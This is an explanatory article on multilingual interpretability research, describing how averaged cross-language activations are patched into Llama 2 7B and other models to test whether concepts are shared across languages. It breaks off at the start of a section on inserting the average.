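# Averaging a concept's representation across languages and asking a language model to define it

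## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model trained on text in many languages can usually translate common words between them, but it is harder to establish what happens inside the model when it does. One question is whether the model represents "book", "Buch" and "libro" as one concept or three. If it represents them as one, a second question is whether it can produce a definition of that concept.

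Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied both questions experimentally in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a paper that appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They averaged the vectors of numbers that a model computes for one word in several languages. They then put the average into the model in place of another word's vector and checked whether the model could translate and define the original word. Most of their measurements come from Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They repeated parts of the work on six other models, all from 2024 or earlier.

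In their notation, a word in capitals stands for a concept, the meaning shared by words in several languages. For example, BOOK is the concept that "book", "Buch" and "libro" all express.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a small program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The French "nuage" (cloud), for example, starts with the token "nu". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

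$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + u_i^{(j)}$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$, and $u_i^{(j)}$ is the update, which layer $j$ computes from the vectors it receives at positions 1 to $i$. If vectors had only two numbers, and a layer received (1, 2) and computed (0.5, −1), the next layer would receive (1.5, 1). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer an activation. (Some papers write "latent" or "hidden state" for the same thing.)

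The update at position $i$ uses nothing from later positions, so information can move only forward through the text. When the model produces a translation at the end of a prompt, any information it uses about the word "Buch" must therefore come from the position of "Buch", directly or through the positions in between.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

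$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A model that only continues text needs to see what kind of continuation the experimenter wants, and a few-shot prompt supplies this by example. Dumas and colleagues used five translated word pairs followed by a word without its translation. A prompt from German to Italian might end like this:

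```
Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
```

The right continuation is "libro", and the experimenters look only at the probability of its first token, so the translation score measures how the model begins a word. Where a language has several words for a concept, as German has "Katze" and "Kater" for CAT, they add up the probabilities of all the first tokens. They also check that no two of the concept-and-language pairs they track share a first token.

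### Activation patching

An activation is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and looking at it reveals little. Activation patching is a way to find out what an activation does by copying it from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes.

Take the German prompt above as the source prompt, the text that supplies the activation. Let the target prompt, which receives it, ask for the French word "citron" (lemon) in Chinese. The experimenter runs the source prompt and saves the activation at the last token of "Buch" after some layer $j$. Then she runs the target prompt, overwrites the activation at the last token of "citron" after the same layer, and lets the run finish. In symbols, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target:

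$$h_{i}^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Without the inserted vector, the model should answer 柠檬 (lemon). If it answers 书 (book) with the vector inserted, the vector carried BOOK in a form that the rest of the model could use, even though the vector came from a German word in a prompt that asked for Italian.

For this test, Dumas and colleagues overwrite the activation after layer $j$ and after every later layer. They do this because the concept seems to enter the activations at the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20 in Llama 2 7B, so patching only one layer would leave some information about LEMON in place.

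### Two hypotheses about concepts and languages

Earlier patching experiments on the same model had indicated that the vector at the end of the prompt encodes the output language some layers before it encodes the concept. Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations.

Under H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It infers from the examples that the answer must be Italian, identifies the concept as BOOK, and then finds the Italian word for BOOK. Such a representation is language-agnostic, meaning that its concept part is the same whether the word came from German or another language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a follow-up study of 26 training checkpoints of the EuroLLM model, traces a similar three-stage picture through recent work, in which the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, does some processing there, and then maps the result into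 the output language.

Under H2, concept and language are always entangled. The model has a German-BOOK and a French-BOOK but no plain BOOK, so the representation is language-specific. To translate from German to Italian, the model must map German-BOOK to Italian-BOOK with machinery for that pair of languages. For ten languages, H2 needs ninety of these mappings, one for each ordered pair, while H1 needs ten routes from concepts to words, one for each output language.

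The hypotheses part ways over averages. Suppose someone averages the activations for BOOK from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If H1 is right, all five contain the same concept part, which survives the averaging, and the model should still be able to translate the result. If H2 is right, the average mixes five different things and may correspond to no concept at all, so the probability of the correct translation should fall. (It did not fall in Llama 2 7B; it rose.)

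H2's prediction is less certain than H1's. Even if concepts and languages are entangled, an average may still work, because the vectors for "Buch" and its Dutch counterpart "boek" might differ but lie so close together that a point between them works as well as either. A working average is therefore evidence against a strong form of H2, in which the vectors are far enough apart to interfere with one another. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways than their test can detect, and that they tried only simple concepts. They did not try words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which other languages lack. The common representation may also be an English one, which languages could share even though it isn't language-neutral.

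### Why similar vectors do not settle the matter

It would be simpler to compare the vectors for "book" and "Buch" directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated sentences may also score high. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) therefore compares the average similarity of 2,000 translated sentence pairs with a baseline calculated from the similarity of each Finnish sentence to 50 random English ones.

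A score well above the baseline does not show that the model uses what the vectors have in common. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the similarity between English questions and their translations stayed almost the same after further training meant to make a version of Qwen2.5-7B forget certain material, at least when the number of examples to forget was small. The paper warns that a high cosine does not guarantee that the model retrieves the same facts. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for exact mathematics, and found that networks can have similar representations while computing different functions, or different representations while computing the same function.

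*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of bilingual models, points out that overlap can also arise because successful models may place their answers in similar regions for reasons unrelated to any exchange between languages. To address this, it compares the overlap within one model with the overlap between separately trained models, then removes the shared directions to see whether performance suffers.

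Some papers separate representational from functional similarity less sharply. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) finds that, in two Qwen3 models, pairs of languages with more similar answers to multiple-choice questions also tend to have more similar representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. In that paper, two representations are functionally similar if they are equally usable for predicting some output. This definition concerns what could be extracted from the vectors, not what the later layers of this particular model do extract.

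The same objection applies to two other popular methods, probes and the logit lens, which can both find information that the model never uses. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to tokens at an intermediate layer, to see which word the activation would yield there. Dumas and colleagues describe all such evidence as valuable but not causal. A patch changes the vector and then lets the model finish its run, so if the answer changes from lemon to book, the later computation must have depended on the new vector.

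### Where patching can mislead

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch traces only the difference between two prompts. For example, if a model is completing "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it handles the language, and may not affect its recall of the fact. A patching result also gives no evidence about prompts unlike those in the experiment, and five-shot lists of single words are a narrow sample of what a language model does.

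Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If copying an activation into a run that lacks some behaviour makes the behaviour appear, the activation was sufficient to produce it. To show that it was necessary, one has to corrupt it in a run that has the behaviour and see whether the behaviour is lost. The BOOK experiment tests sufficiency. It can show that an average over languages is enough to make the model write 书, but not that the model relies on anything like that average when it ordinarily translates "Buch". A test of necessity can also be hard to interpret, because backup components may compensate for a damaged one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss.

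Dumas and colleagues report probabilities, which both methods papers advise against relying on. The same change inside the model can have a small effect on a probability in one prompt and a large effect in another. For example, adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7% but a probability of 27% to 73%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

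They also warn about patching several layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, joint patches on a factual-recall task had peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. The BOOK patch covers layer $j$ and every later layer, so a strong result at layer 10 would reflect the combined effect of patching all those layers and would not show that the concept is located at layer 10.

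The most relevant caution for averages is about using vectors the model would never compute by itself. Zhang and Nanda observed the effect of unnatural input in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must supply one of two names. Certain components normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name, but when random noise corrupted the input, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Patching from one real prompt into another avoids that kind of noise, but an average over five languages is still not a vector the model computed from any prompt.

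Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can go wrong. They built a circuit of three units that sorts inputs into class A and class B, then moved class-B vectors towards A by adding the difference between the class averages. This flipped the circuit's decision, but in one of their two cases only because it activated a unit that stays at zero for every natural input, so the circuit reached the right answer in a way it never does on natural inputs. Averaging real activations is a milder intervention, because the result lies between vectors that the model does produce. But with the weights they give, the average of the two natural class-A vectors leaves all three units at zero, and the circuit no longer assigns it to class A, although it assigns both original vectors to that class.

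It is uncertain how often language models take such hidden routes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for these routes in four unmodified models of up to seven billion parameters. Among successful patches that swapped in a whole activation, they found none that depended heavily on later neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because when they planted hidden routes, their check caught 80–94% of those that pushed single neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. They did not test averages over languages.

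### The test in order

1. Choose a concept and write source prompts in which words from several languages express it.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activations at the last token of the word.
3. Average them separately at each layer. The result is the mean concept vector.
4. Insert it into a translation prompt about a different concept, and measure the probability of the source concept in the target language. Compare this with a patch from a single source prompt.
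5. Insert it into a definition prompt, which consists of a few words with their definitions and then a word without one, and let the model write.
6. Score what it writes against dictionary definitions of the right concept and of other concepts.
7. Look for other explanations, such as hints in the target prompt or a representation that is English underneath.

There are three claims to distinguish, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The first is that the average is usable, meaning that the model can act on it, and steps 3 and 4 concern this claim. The second is that the definition is accurate, which steps 5 and 6 concern. A model might correctly translate an inserted vector as 书 and still define it as "an object found in the home", or it might produce a good definition with help from the surrounding prompt. The third claim, that the languages share the concept,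 is the hardest to establish. An average can be usable and its definition accurate merely because the separate vectors lie close together. The average can also fail when the languages do share a concept, if the later layers cannot handle a vector that no text would have produced.

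## Building a mean concept vector

Averaging the activations for BOOK requires words for it in several languages, a prompt to put each word in, and a position in the prompt from which to take the activation. Each choice affects what the average contains.

### Concepts and their words

Dumas and colleagues started with 200 picturable words in Basic English, a reduced vocabulary for learners, and looked up translations in BabelNet, a network that groups words from many languages by meaning. An earlier study of the same translation task used GPT-4's translations, with one right answer per word. BabelNet gives several translations, such as "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" for SHOP in French, and a model that begins to write any of the three gets credit.

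Each synonym adds its own first token, however, which makes the rule against shared first tokens harder to satisfy. Suppose a tokenizer cut the Italian "libro" (book) and "limone" (lemon) after "li". The probability of "li" would then count towards both BOOK and LEMON, so it couldn't show whether a patch had replaced one with the other. To avoid this, the selection procedure shuffles all combinations of a source word and a target word and goes through them until it has 200 pairs. It skips a pair if both words express the same concept or if their translations share a first token in any language of the experiment.

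These pairs reuse a small set of concepts. In the paper's first patching experiment, which patches the end of the prompt rather than the word, the 200 pairs contain 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts, so each source concept appears about five times. The paper computes 95% confidence intervals over the 200 pairs. If the calculation assumes that pairs sharing a concept are independent, the intervals are probably too narrow to show how well the result would carry over to new concepts.

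*When Meanings Meet* uses a larger and more varied vocabulary, taken from Multi-SimLex, a collection of 1,888 word pairs with human similarity ratings and human translations into other languages. The researchers ignored the ratings and the original pairings and used the collection as a dictionary, which gave them 2,147 concepts in 11 languages. They used only nouns, because other parts of speech may behave differently, and chose 256 source and target pairs that cover 398 concepts. The two concepts in a pair may not share a word in any of the 11 languages. Shared first tokens matter less because the researchers let the model finish its word and compare the whole word with the expected translation. "Organ" and "organizer", for example, may begin with the same token, and a first-token score would not distinguish them.

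They also tried adding synonyms from BabelNet but gave up. Multi-SimLex includes abstract and rare words such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine", and BabelNet lists too many synonyms for such words. It expanded "acid", for example, into many street names for LSD. With long synonym lists in 11 languages, very few pairs remained that had no word in common. But automatic scoring without synonyms is too strict. When the model translated the French "balustrade" as "balustrade", the translation was marked wrong because the dataset's answer was "rail". Native speakers therefore judged many of the outputs individually.

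Words with several senses are a problem for both datasets. The French "femme" means both "wife" and "woman", and "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". A model that answers "woman" when the dataset expects "wife" has translated the word correctly but missed the concept. The English "book" can also mean "to reserve", but the German "Buch" cannot. Averaging over several languages may favour the sense that their words share, so some of the apparent gain from averaging may come from resolving this ambiguity.

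### The prompt and the position of the activation

The source prompt is the translation prompt described earlier, with five examples, but it stops in the middle of the last line. With everyday words filled in, the German prompt for BOOK looks like this:

```
Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
Deutsch: "Wolke" - Italiano: "nuvola"
Deutsch: "Ameise" - Italiano: "formica"
Deutsch: "Tür" - Italiano: "porta"
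Deutsch: "Hund" - Italiano: "cane"
Deutsch: "Buch
```

The last line lacks even its closing quotation mark, so the final position in the prompt is the last token of "Buch".

Because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, the last token of a word is the first position where the whole word is available. Later positions, such as the closing quotation mark, may also hold information about BOOK, but mixed with information about what to write next. Dumas and colleagues say only that they expect the model to store the concept at the word's last token. Cutting the prompt after that token does not change the saved activation.

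Other studies take their vectors from more than the last token. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a word because it studies early layers, where most of the information about a word is still at the word's own positions. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses whole sentences and either averages the last few tokens or joins their vectors end to end. An informal test with the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal. This signal loss should be smaller for a word of one or two tokens than for a sentence. A patch also has to go into one position of the target prompt, where a vector from one position fits more naturally than an average over several.

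### Which prompts go into the average

For the mean concept vector, Dumas and colleagues used five source prompts with different input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The words for BOOK are "Buch", "boek", "书", "libro" and "книга". If $S_1$ to $S_k$ are the source prompts and $h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(S_i)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $S_i$ after layer $j$, the mean concept vector at that layer is

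$$m_{\text{BOOK}}^{(j)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(S_i)$$

Here $k$ is 5, and BOOK has one such vector for every layer.

The prompts also use different output languages (Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean). Five Italian answers come before "Buch", so the activation may already contain some information about Italian. If all five prompts asked for Italian, all five activations would contain this information and it would remain in the average.

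The choice of input languages has a flaw. The target prompt asks for a translation from French into Chinese, and Chinese is one of the five input languages, so one of the five source words is 书, the word that the patch should make the model write. Dumas and colleagues compare the average with a single source prompt that goes from German to Italian and contains no Chinese. If the average does better, part of the reason could be that one of its five source words is the answer.

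*When Meanings Meet* is stricter, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. For a target prompt from French into English, seven languages remain (Spanish, Mandarin Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese), and the average covers all 42 ordered pairs. When the target language is Mandarin, the average still includes Cantonese, which often uses the same characters for a word, so even this design doesn't fully separate the sources from the answer.

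All 42 prompts also translate the same example concepts. For the source concept CURTAIN, the paper's examples are the words for pollution, depression, structure, action and bone in each prompt's pair of languages. Using the same examples makes the prompts easier to compare, but anything the examples contribute to the activation is common to all 42 prompts and will not average out.

### Three toy cases

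Dumas and colleagues explain with a simple sum why averaging should work under H1, the hypothesis that the model represents concept and language independently. They treat the activation for BOOK in language $i$ as a concept part $z_{\text{BOOK}}$ plus a language part $z_i$. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_i\right) = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

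Averaging keeps the concept part at full strength. Its effect on the language parts depends on their directions. The next three cases show how much this matters, using made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

The cases compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length. This suits Llama 2, which rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the direction of an inserted vector matters much more than its length.

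**Case (a): a shared concept and unrelated language parts.** Let the concept part have length 3 and each language part length 2, all at right angles to one another. With one coordinate for BOOK and one for each language, German gives (3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), Dutch gives (3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The cosine between the German vector and the pure concept part is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.83$$

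The average of the five vectors is (3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Its language part has shrunk from length 2 to $2/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.89, and the cosine rises to

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2/5}} \approx 0.96$$

Most of the gain comes from the first few languages. Two languages give 0.90, three give 0.93, and seven give 0.97. The 42 prompts in *When Meanings Meet* use each of seven input languages six times, so they count as only seven for the input-language part.

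Acevedo and colleagues give the same reason for averaging: a mean should keep what its members share and average out the rest. They tested this on sentences in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Then they took the vectors of the English original and an English paraphrase, and removed from each the direction of its own six-language average. This strongly reduced the similarity between originals and paraphrases. The averages contained no English, so they must have captured something that the English sentences also had.

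**Case (b): a shared language part.** Now suppose the five language parts, still of length 2, all point the same way. Each language's vector is (3, 2), and so is the average. The cosine with the concept part stays at 0.83 however many languages are averaged, because averaging does not cancel a part they all share.

Real activations probably contain both kinds of part. If each vector from case (a) gets an extra common part of length 2, the mean's cosine with the concept rises from 0.73 for one language to 0.81 for five, and adding more languages can't raise it above 0.83.

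The common part could come from the format, since every source word is a noun in quotation marks after five examples. It could also be English. If the model turned each of the five words into something like "book", the average would keep that English part in full. For comparison, Dumas and colleagues also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples. That average keeps the German part, which all five prompts share, while the effects of the particular examples shrink.

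**Case (c): no shared concept at all.** Suppose that H2 is right in an extreme form. German-BOOK, Dutch-BOOK, Chinese-BOOK, Spanish-BOOK and Russian-BOOK are five vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The average is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and its cosine with each of the five is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{5 \times 0.2^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45$$

An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.45 between the average and each language's vector for BOOK therefore shows that the average resembles each of them far more than it resembles an unrelated vector, even though the five languages' vectors share nothing.

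Whether the model could use such an average depends on how the later layers respond to it. Suppose each language's BOOK has its own route to the Chinese word 书, and each route raises the score of 书 in proportion to how well the vector matches it. German-BOOK alone gives a match of 1 on one route. The average, rescaled to length 1, gives a match of 0.45 on each of five routes, or 2.24 in total, so it would make 书 more likely than any single language's vector would. But if each route responds only to a match above 0.5, none of them responds to the average and the translation fails.

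This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Dumas and colleagues expected interference under H2 and write that the improvement from averaging "only makes sense under H1". That is true if routes have thresholds or if mixed signals disturb one another, but if the routes simply add up, H2 predicts an improvement too. Including the Chinese word among the sources makes an improvement under H2 even easier to get, because part of the average would then be Chinese-BOOK, which may need no translation. A usable average therefore does not refute H2 by itself, and telling case (a) from case (c) takes other experiments, such as averages that leave out the output language.

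### Subtracting each language's average

The toy cases also show why a raw similarity score needs a baseline. In case (a) the cosine between the vectors for "Buch" and "boek" is 9/13, or 0.69, and in case (c) it is 0. Adding the same vector of length 2 to every activation in case (c) raises the cosine between German-BOOK and Dutch-BOOK to 4/5, or 0.8. This is higher than in case (a), even though the two still have no concept in common.

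Wybitul and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They think of each activation as a component common to all words plus a component specific to the word, and note that the common component dominates cosine similarities unless it is removed. To remove it, they subtracted the average activation of 100 varied words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge".

With several languages, each can have its own common component, so researchers subtract a separate average for each. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on searching documents in many languages, credits this procedure to Libovický and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020. For $M$ concepts, the centred vector for concept $c$ in language $\ell$ is

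$$\tilde{h}_{c,\ell} = h_{c,\ell} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'=1}^{M} h_{c',\ell}$$

The German average is the mean of the vectors for the German words for BOOK, LEMON, CLOUD and the other concepts. If their meanings are varied enough to cancel, the average mostly represents German, and subtracting it from the vector for "Buch" leaves mostly BOOK. Centring would make the five vectors for BOOK identical in case (a), with a cosine of 1, and leave them at right angles in case (c), with or without the common part.

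The same averaging can also isolate the language part of a representation. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses it this way to steer a model towards a language. The method averages over all the tokens of translated texts in each language, averages those results over the languages to estimate the content, and subtracts that estimate from each language's average.

Subtraction can also create similarity. Take two unrelated vectors of length 1 at right angles, and subtract from both a third vector of length 1 at right angles to them. The results have a cosine of 0.5, because both now contain the third vector with a minus sign. Acevedo and colleagues show an example in which subtracting averages directly from pairs of sentences introduced spurious signals. They therefore removed only as much of the average's direction as each sentence vector contained:

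$$X - \frac{X \cdot T}{\lVert T \rVert^2}\,T$$

where $X$ is the sentence vector and $T$ the average. Language averages carry less of this risk, since each one comes from the vectors from which it is subtracted, but a study that centres its vectors still needs a control to show that the procedure did not produce the result.

Centring is useful for comparing vectors, but less obviously so for patching. If every concept's average uses the same five languages, centring before averaging subtracts the same vector from each average. This changes the cosines between concepts but not the difference between the BOOK and LEMON vectors. It also removes whatever all words have in common, which the later layers may need in order to treat the vector as a word. Dumas and colleagues inserted the average without centring.

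### Measuring the shared part in a translation model

The toy cases don't show how large the concept and language parts are in a real model. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) measured them in NLLB-200, a Meta model that translates between 200 languages. NLLB-200 has an encoder, which turns the input text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation from them. Mathewson took the measurements from the last encoder layer of a 600-million-parameter version.

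The words come from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words for things such as body parts, natural phenomena, simple actions and pronouns. Linguists use it to compare languages because these words change slowly and are rarely borrowed. Mathewson took 101 concepts in 135 languages, which gives 13,635 vectors. He ran each word through the encoder twice, once alone and once inside the English sentence "I saw a … near the river." Where a word had several tokens, he averaged their vectors.

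The analysis splits each vector into four parts:

$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_\ell + \varepsilon_{c,\ell}$$

The term $\bar{e}$ is the average of all 13,635 vectors. The concept part $\mu_c$ is the concept's average over all languages minus $\bar{e}$, and the language part $\lambda_\ell$ is the language's average over all concepts minus $\bar{e}$. The remainder $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$ is what is specific to one concept in one language. Centring removes $\bar{e}$ and $\lambda_\ell$, leaving $\mu_c$ and $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$.

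Mathewson then calculated how much of the total variation each part accounts for, and how strongly the vectors cluster by concept. The clustering measure is the average distance between the concepts' vectors, each averaged over the languages, divided by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. Distance is 1 minus the cosine, and a ratio near 1 means that the vectors hardly cluster by concept.

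| | Word alone | Word in the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation from the concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variation from the language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Ratio before centring | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Ratio after centring by language | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| The same, with only pairs of languages in different scripts | 2.60 | 2.94 |

For words on their own, the ratio is barely above 1 before centring, and subtracting each language's average more than doubles it, so the raw similarities can hide shared concepts. When the words are placed in an English sentence, the ratio is high even before centring, and the language part nearly disappears. However, the encoder mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector, and those words are the same for every language. The figures for single words are therefore better evidence, because none of their similarity comes from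 a shared sentence.

Three controls test whether centring itself produces the clustering. Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language, so that the German vector for WATER might be labelled NIGHT, and the ratio fell to 1.01. Subtracting one overall average from every vector, instead of a separate average for each language, gave a ratio of 1.76 for single words, well below 2.46. The difference comes almost entirely from words for the same concept moving closer together. Their average distance is 0.574 after subtracting the overall average and 0.411 after subtracting each language's own average. The third control compares only languages with different writing systems, where shared spelling cannot bring words together, and the effect of centring is slightly larger.

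If every concept in every language had its own unrelated vector, as in case (c), the concept part would account for less than 1% of the variation and the remainder for about 98%. Mathewson's figure for the concept part is 44.7% for single words, so the model is far from case (c). It doesn't fit case (a) perfectly either, because a clean sum of concept and language would leave no remainder apart from noise, and the actual remainder is about 30%.

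Part of the remainder is systematic. When a language shifts the vector for MAN away from the sum of its concept and language parts, it tends to shift WOMAN in a similar direction. For single words, the average cosine between the two remainders was 0.23 over 15 pairs of related concepts and −0.01 over 7 unrelated pairs. Concept and language are therefore partly entangled in NLLB-200, although much of a concept's representation is shared across languages. Averaging over languages would shrink these shifts along with the language parts, so it would also shrink any slight differences between languages in the concept itself.

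It is unclear how far this carries over to Llama 2. NLLB-200 was trained to translate in thousands of directions, which tends to favor aligned representations across languages, whereas Llama 2 was trained to predict the next token, mostly in English. Mathewson also acknowledges that the study covers only one, reduced version of NLLB-200. The study's similarity figures, like others of their kind, don't show whether the model uses the shared part.

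The study suggests that the patching experiments use favourable material. Some kinds of concept had more similar vectors across languages than others. With words in the English sentence, and after a correction for directions that dominate all the vectors, the average cosine between languages was 0.77 for people, 0.72 for nature and 0.45 for pronouns and similar words. Dumas and colleagues and *When Meanings Meet* chose picturable words and nouns, which are probably among the easiest to average. The languages may also be easy. In NLLB-200, the 40 languages with the most training data had an average distance of 0.24 from the others, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95, and German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian all have plenty of text.

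Borrowed words are a further risk. In a comparison over 39 languages, modern international words such as "radio", "coffee" and "hotel" had an average cosine of 0.89, against 0.80 for the Swadesh list. Mathewson attributes the difference to spelling, since the international words are about twice as similar in written form. If an experimenter averaged the vectors for "radio" in five languages, those vectors might be similar because the words are spelled almost identically. "Buch" and "boek" have a little of this problem, while "书" and "книга" look like neither.

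## Testing the vector by making the model translate it

Before averaging, Dumas and colleagues ran an exploratory experiment on Llama 2 7B to find when the output language and the concept reach the end of a translation prompt. The result helped them choose where to insert the averaged vector.

### Patching the end of the prompt

The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of a German word. The target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. After five examples each, the two prompts end like this:

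```
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, which is where the experimenters patch. They patch one layer at a time and let the later layers compute as usual, repeating this for all 32 layers (0 to 31) and 200 pairs of prompts. The model could express either concept in either output language, so they track four answers: 柠檬 and "limone" for LEMON, and 书 and "libro" for BOOK.

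| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone | target prompt | source prompt |
| 16 or 17 to 31 | libro | source prompt | source prompt |

The paper is inconsistent about layer 16. Its results section puts the layer in both of the last two ranges, while a diagram caption starts the last range at layer 17. This matters little because the concept seems to appear over several layers.

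When the vector from the "Buch" prompt is inserted after layer 14, layers 15 to 31 can still read "citron" in the target prompt, and the model outputs "limone". The target prompt doesn't mention Italian, so the instruction to write Italian must have come with the vector. The concept BOOK either did not come with it or came in a form that did not affect the answer. The same patch after layer 20 produces "libro", so by then the vector contains both the instruction and the concept.

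Patching in the middle range of layers shows that the output language reaches the end of the prompt before the concept does. If the concept arrived first, patching at a layer between the two arrivals would carry over BOOK but not Italian, and the model would write 书, the Chinese word for "book". Dumas and colleagues did not observe this answer.

Results from the early layers are harder to interpret. If a patch there changes nothing, it may have inserted nothing relevant, or later layers may have made up for it. Dumas and colleagues therefore patched in activations from prompts with no sensible task. One kind kept the format but paired random words in random languages, such as the German for CAT with the Italian for DOG. These activations did no harm up to layer 11, so the model needs nothing specific to the translation from this position before layer 12. The position could still hold some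 information about the language in those earlier layers, as long as later layers can read it again from the examples.

In those layers, the position seems to contain a marker for where the answer goes. When the source prompt contained only a label and a quotation mark, the probability of 柠檬 fell from layer 4 onwards. When the source prompt used "@" in place of quotation marks, the patch lowered the probability in the earliest layers but had little effect in layers 5 to 11, perhaps because the model had by then turned either symbol into the same marker. Shuffling all the characters of the source prompt brought the probability close to zero.

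Dumas and colleagues repeated the exploratory experiment on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. In the last three, "limone" rose less in the middle layers, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept closer to the same time.

An unreviewed student project, *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models* (Sándor, 2025), independently replicated the result using Llama 3.1 8B, with Russian instead of Chinese as the output language in the target prompt. With 200 samples, the three ranges appeared in the same order.

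### Patching the word

The exploratory experiment could not make the model write 书, because the output language reaches the end of the prompt before the concept does. A vector taken from there late enough to contain BOOK also contains Italian. To change the concept and keep Chinese as the output language, the experimenters had to intervene at the word itself. They used the patch introduced earlier, which replaces the vectors at the last token of "citron" with those from "Buch" after layer $j$ and every later layer. The model computes all other positions as usual, so from then on the end of the prompt can receive only BOOK, and not LEMON, from the last token of "citron". They repeated this for each starting layer $j$.

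When the patch starts at any layer from 0 to 15, 书 gets a very high probability. When it starts at layer 16 or later, the model tends to write 柠檬, because LEMON has already reached the end of the prompt. This matches the exploratory experiment, in which the concept began to reach the end of the prompt at about layer 16.

Of the successful cases, starting at layer 15 is the hardest test, because layers 0 to 15 can first copy LEMON from "citron" to the tokens after it, such as the closing quotation mark. The model still writes 书, so any such copies have little influence on the answer.

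Success with a single source prompt does not favour either hypothesis. Under H1, where concept and language are independent, the vector supplies BOOK and the model finds the Chinese word. Under H2, where they are entangled, the vector supplies German-BOOK and the model uses its German-to-Chinese mapping. H2 also has to assume that the model selects the German mapping based on the inserted vector alone, since all the examples in the target prompt are French.

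### Inserting the average

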